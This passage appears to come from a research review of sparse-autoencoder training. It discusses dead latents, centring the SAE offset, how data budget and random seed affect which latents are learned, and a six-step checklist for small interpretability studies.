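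Dead latents can revive, but their speed depends heavily on why they died. On synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that TopK had excluded revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the selected latents weakened. Latents that the ReLU had silenced could revive only as the SAE's offset **b**ₚᵣₑ slowly moved toward the mean. After two million steps, the offset had covered about 90% of the distance to the mean at γ = 20, but only 50–70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75–90% of the latents were still dead. At 4,096 samples per step, two million steps require about eight billion samples, over 100 times as many as one pass through ImageNet supplies with CLIP B/32.

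AuxK, an extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, helped at moderate γ but much less at high γ. A simpler way to reduce dead latents is to set the offset to the centre of the activations before training. On a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, this reduced the share of latents that were initially dead from 83% to almost none. For a DINOv3 SAE, it also raised the MonoSemanticity scores, which had been close to zero for almost all latents.

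Centring does not always prevent dead latents. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, TopK selects only latents close to those directions. Simon and colleagues found this problem in early layers of the largest DINOv3 model. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed the dead latents there.

The same mechanism may have contributed to the many dead latents that Joseph and colleagues found for class tokens in CLIP's early layers. The class token varies little between images in those layers, so its mean should be large compared with its variation. Measuring γ there would test this. Gu and colleagues' SAEs on DINOv3 have almost no dead latents on birds and cars, so the problem does not affect every SAE on that model.

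### Whether more data produces the same latents

An SAE's L0 can stabilize while its latents are still changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million token activations with SAEs trained on 500 million, for three language models.

To compare two SAEs, they paired each latent in one with exactly one latent in the other, so that the total similarity of the directions was as high as possible. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder columns. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

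| Budget | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2.2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction converged much earlier than the latents did. A ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents preserved 99.3% of the language model's performance after 5 million activations and 99.5% after 500 million. Its L0 fell by only 8%, from 1,400 to 1,290. The smaller run would have looked nearly as good to a researcher who checked only L0 and reconstruction, although the latents were still changing.

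The choice of data affected L0 about as much as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues selected 5 million activations to be as different from each other as possible, instead of at random. L0 was then 1,299, almost the same as with 500 million random activations. The selection favoured long activation vectors, and reconstruction was slightly worse. Two SAEs can therefore have the same L0 for unrelated reasons.

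It is unclear whether the smaller runs did worse because they had too few distinct activations or too few updates. Ghosh and colleagues state that each activation is used once and that all budgets have the same number of optimisation steps. These statements can't both be true, because with their batch size of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000.

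The SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints, both latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely otherwise. The agreement might well have been lower with different starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this influence. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. By the same criterion of 0.7, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Across nine SAEs with different seeds, on average about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Two wider SAEs trained with different seeds on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

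So even training on 8 billion tokens doesn't produce a unique set of latents, and 100% would be the wrong baseline for the 29% that Ghosh and colleagues found. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while more latents or a higher *k* reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Firing rate poorly predicted which latents would recur across SAEs. The most frequent latents appeared in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, but between these extremes, many latents that appeared in only one SAE fired more often on average than the shared ones. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones also had descriptions that predicted their activity well. A single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that another seed would find.

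Both studies are about text, so the numbers may differ for images, but the scale of the data is still a reason for caution. One pass through ImageNet gives about 65 million vectors from CLIP B/32, close to the 50 million at which Ghosh and colleagues found 29% agreement, and many of these vectors come from the same pictures. Class tokens give only 1.3 million distinct vectors, fewer than the smallest budget in their study.

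### Checks for small or short studies

1. Choose the number of images from the lowest firing rate that matters. To have a 95% chance of seeing a latent with rate *f* at least once, use about 3/*f* images. A rate of 0.03% requires 10,000 images, and 0.003% requires 100,000. If fewer are available, call silent latents "silent on *N* images" and give the limit of 3/*N*.
2. Hold out whole images, not individual patches, since patches from a training image would make the test too easy. Compare L0, reconstruction error and the share of silent latents between equal numbers of training and held-out images. A large difference in reconstruction suggests memorisation.
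3. Compute confidence intervals by resampling images. Draw *N* images with replacement, keep all the patches of each, recompute the firing rates, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For a latent with no activity, every resample gives zero, so use 3/*N* instead.
4. Measure γ on a sample of activations before training, after scaling each vector to a common mean and spread as Simon and colleagues do. If it is well above 1, set the SAE's offset to the centre of the activations.
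5. Plot L0, the median firing rate and the share of silent latents against the number of updates, always on the same held-out images. If any curve is still moving at the end, train for longer or report the slope along with the final value. For a TopK SAE, leave out L0, which can't move.
6. Train at least three SAEs that differ only in their seed. Report how much the sparsity figures vary between them and what share of latents recurs by the 0.7 criterion. Before interpreting a particular latent, look for its partner in the other SAEs and compare the firing rates of the two on the same images.
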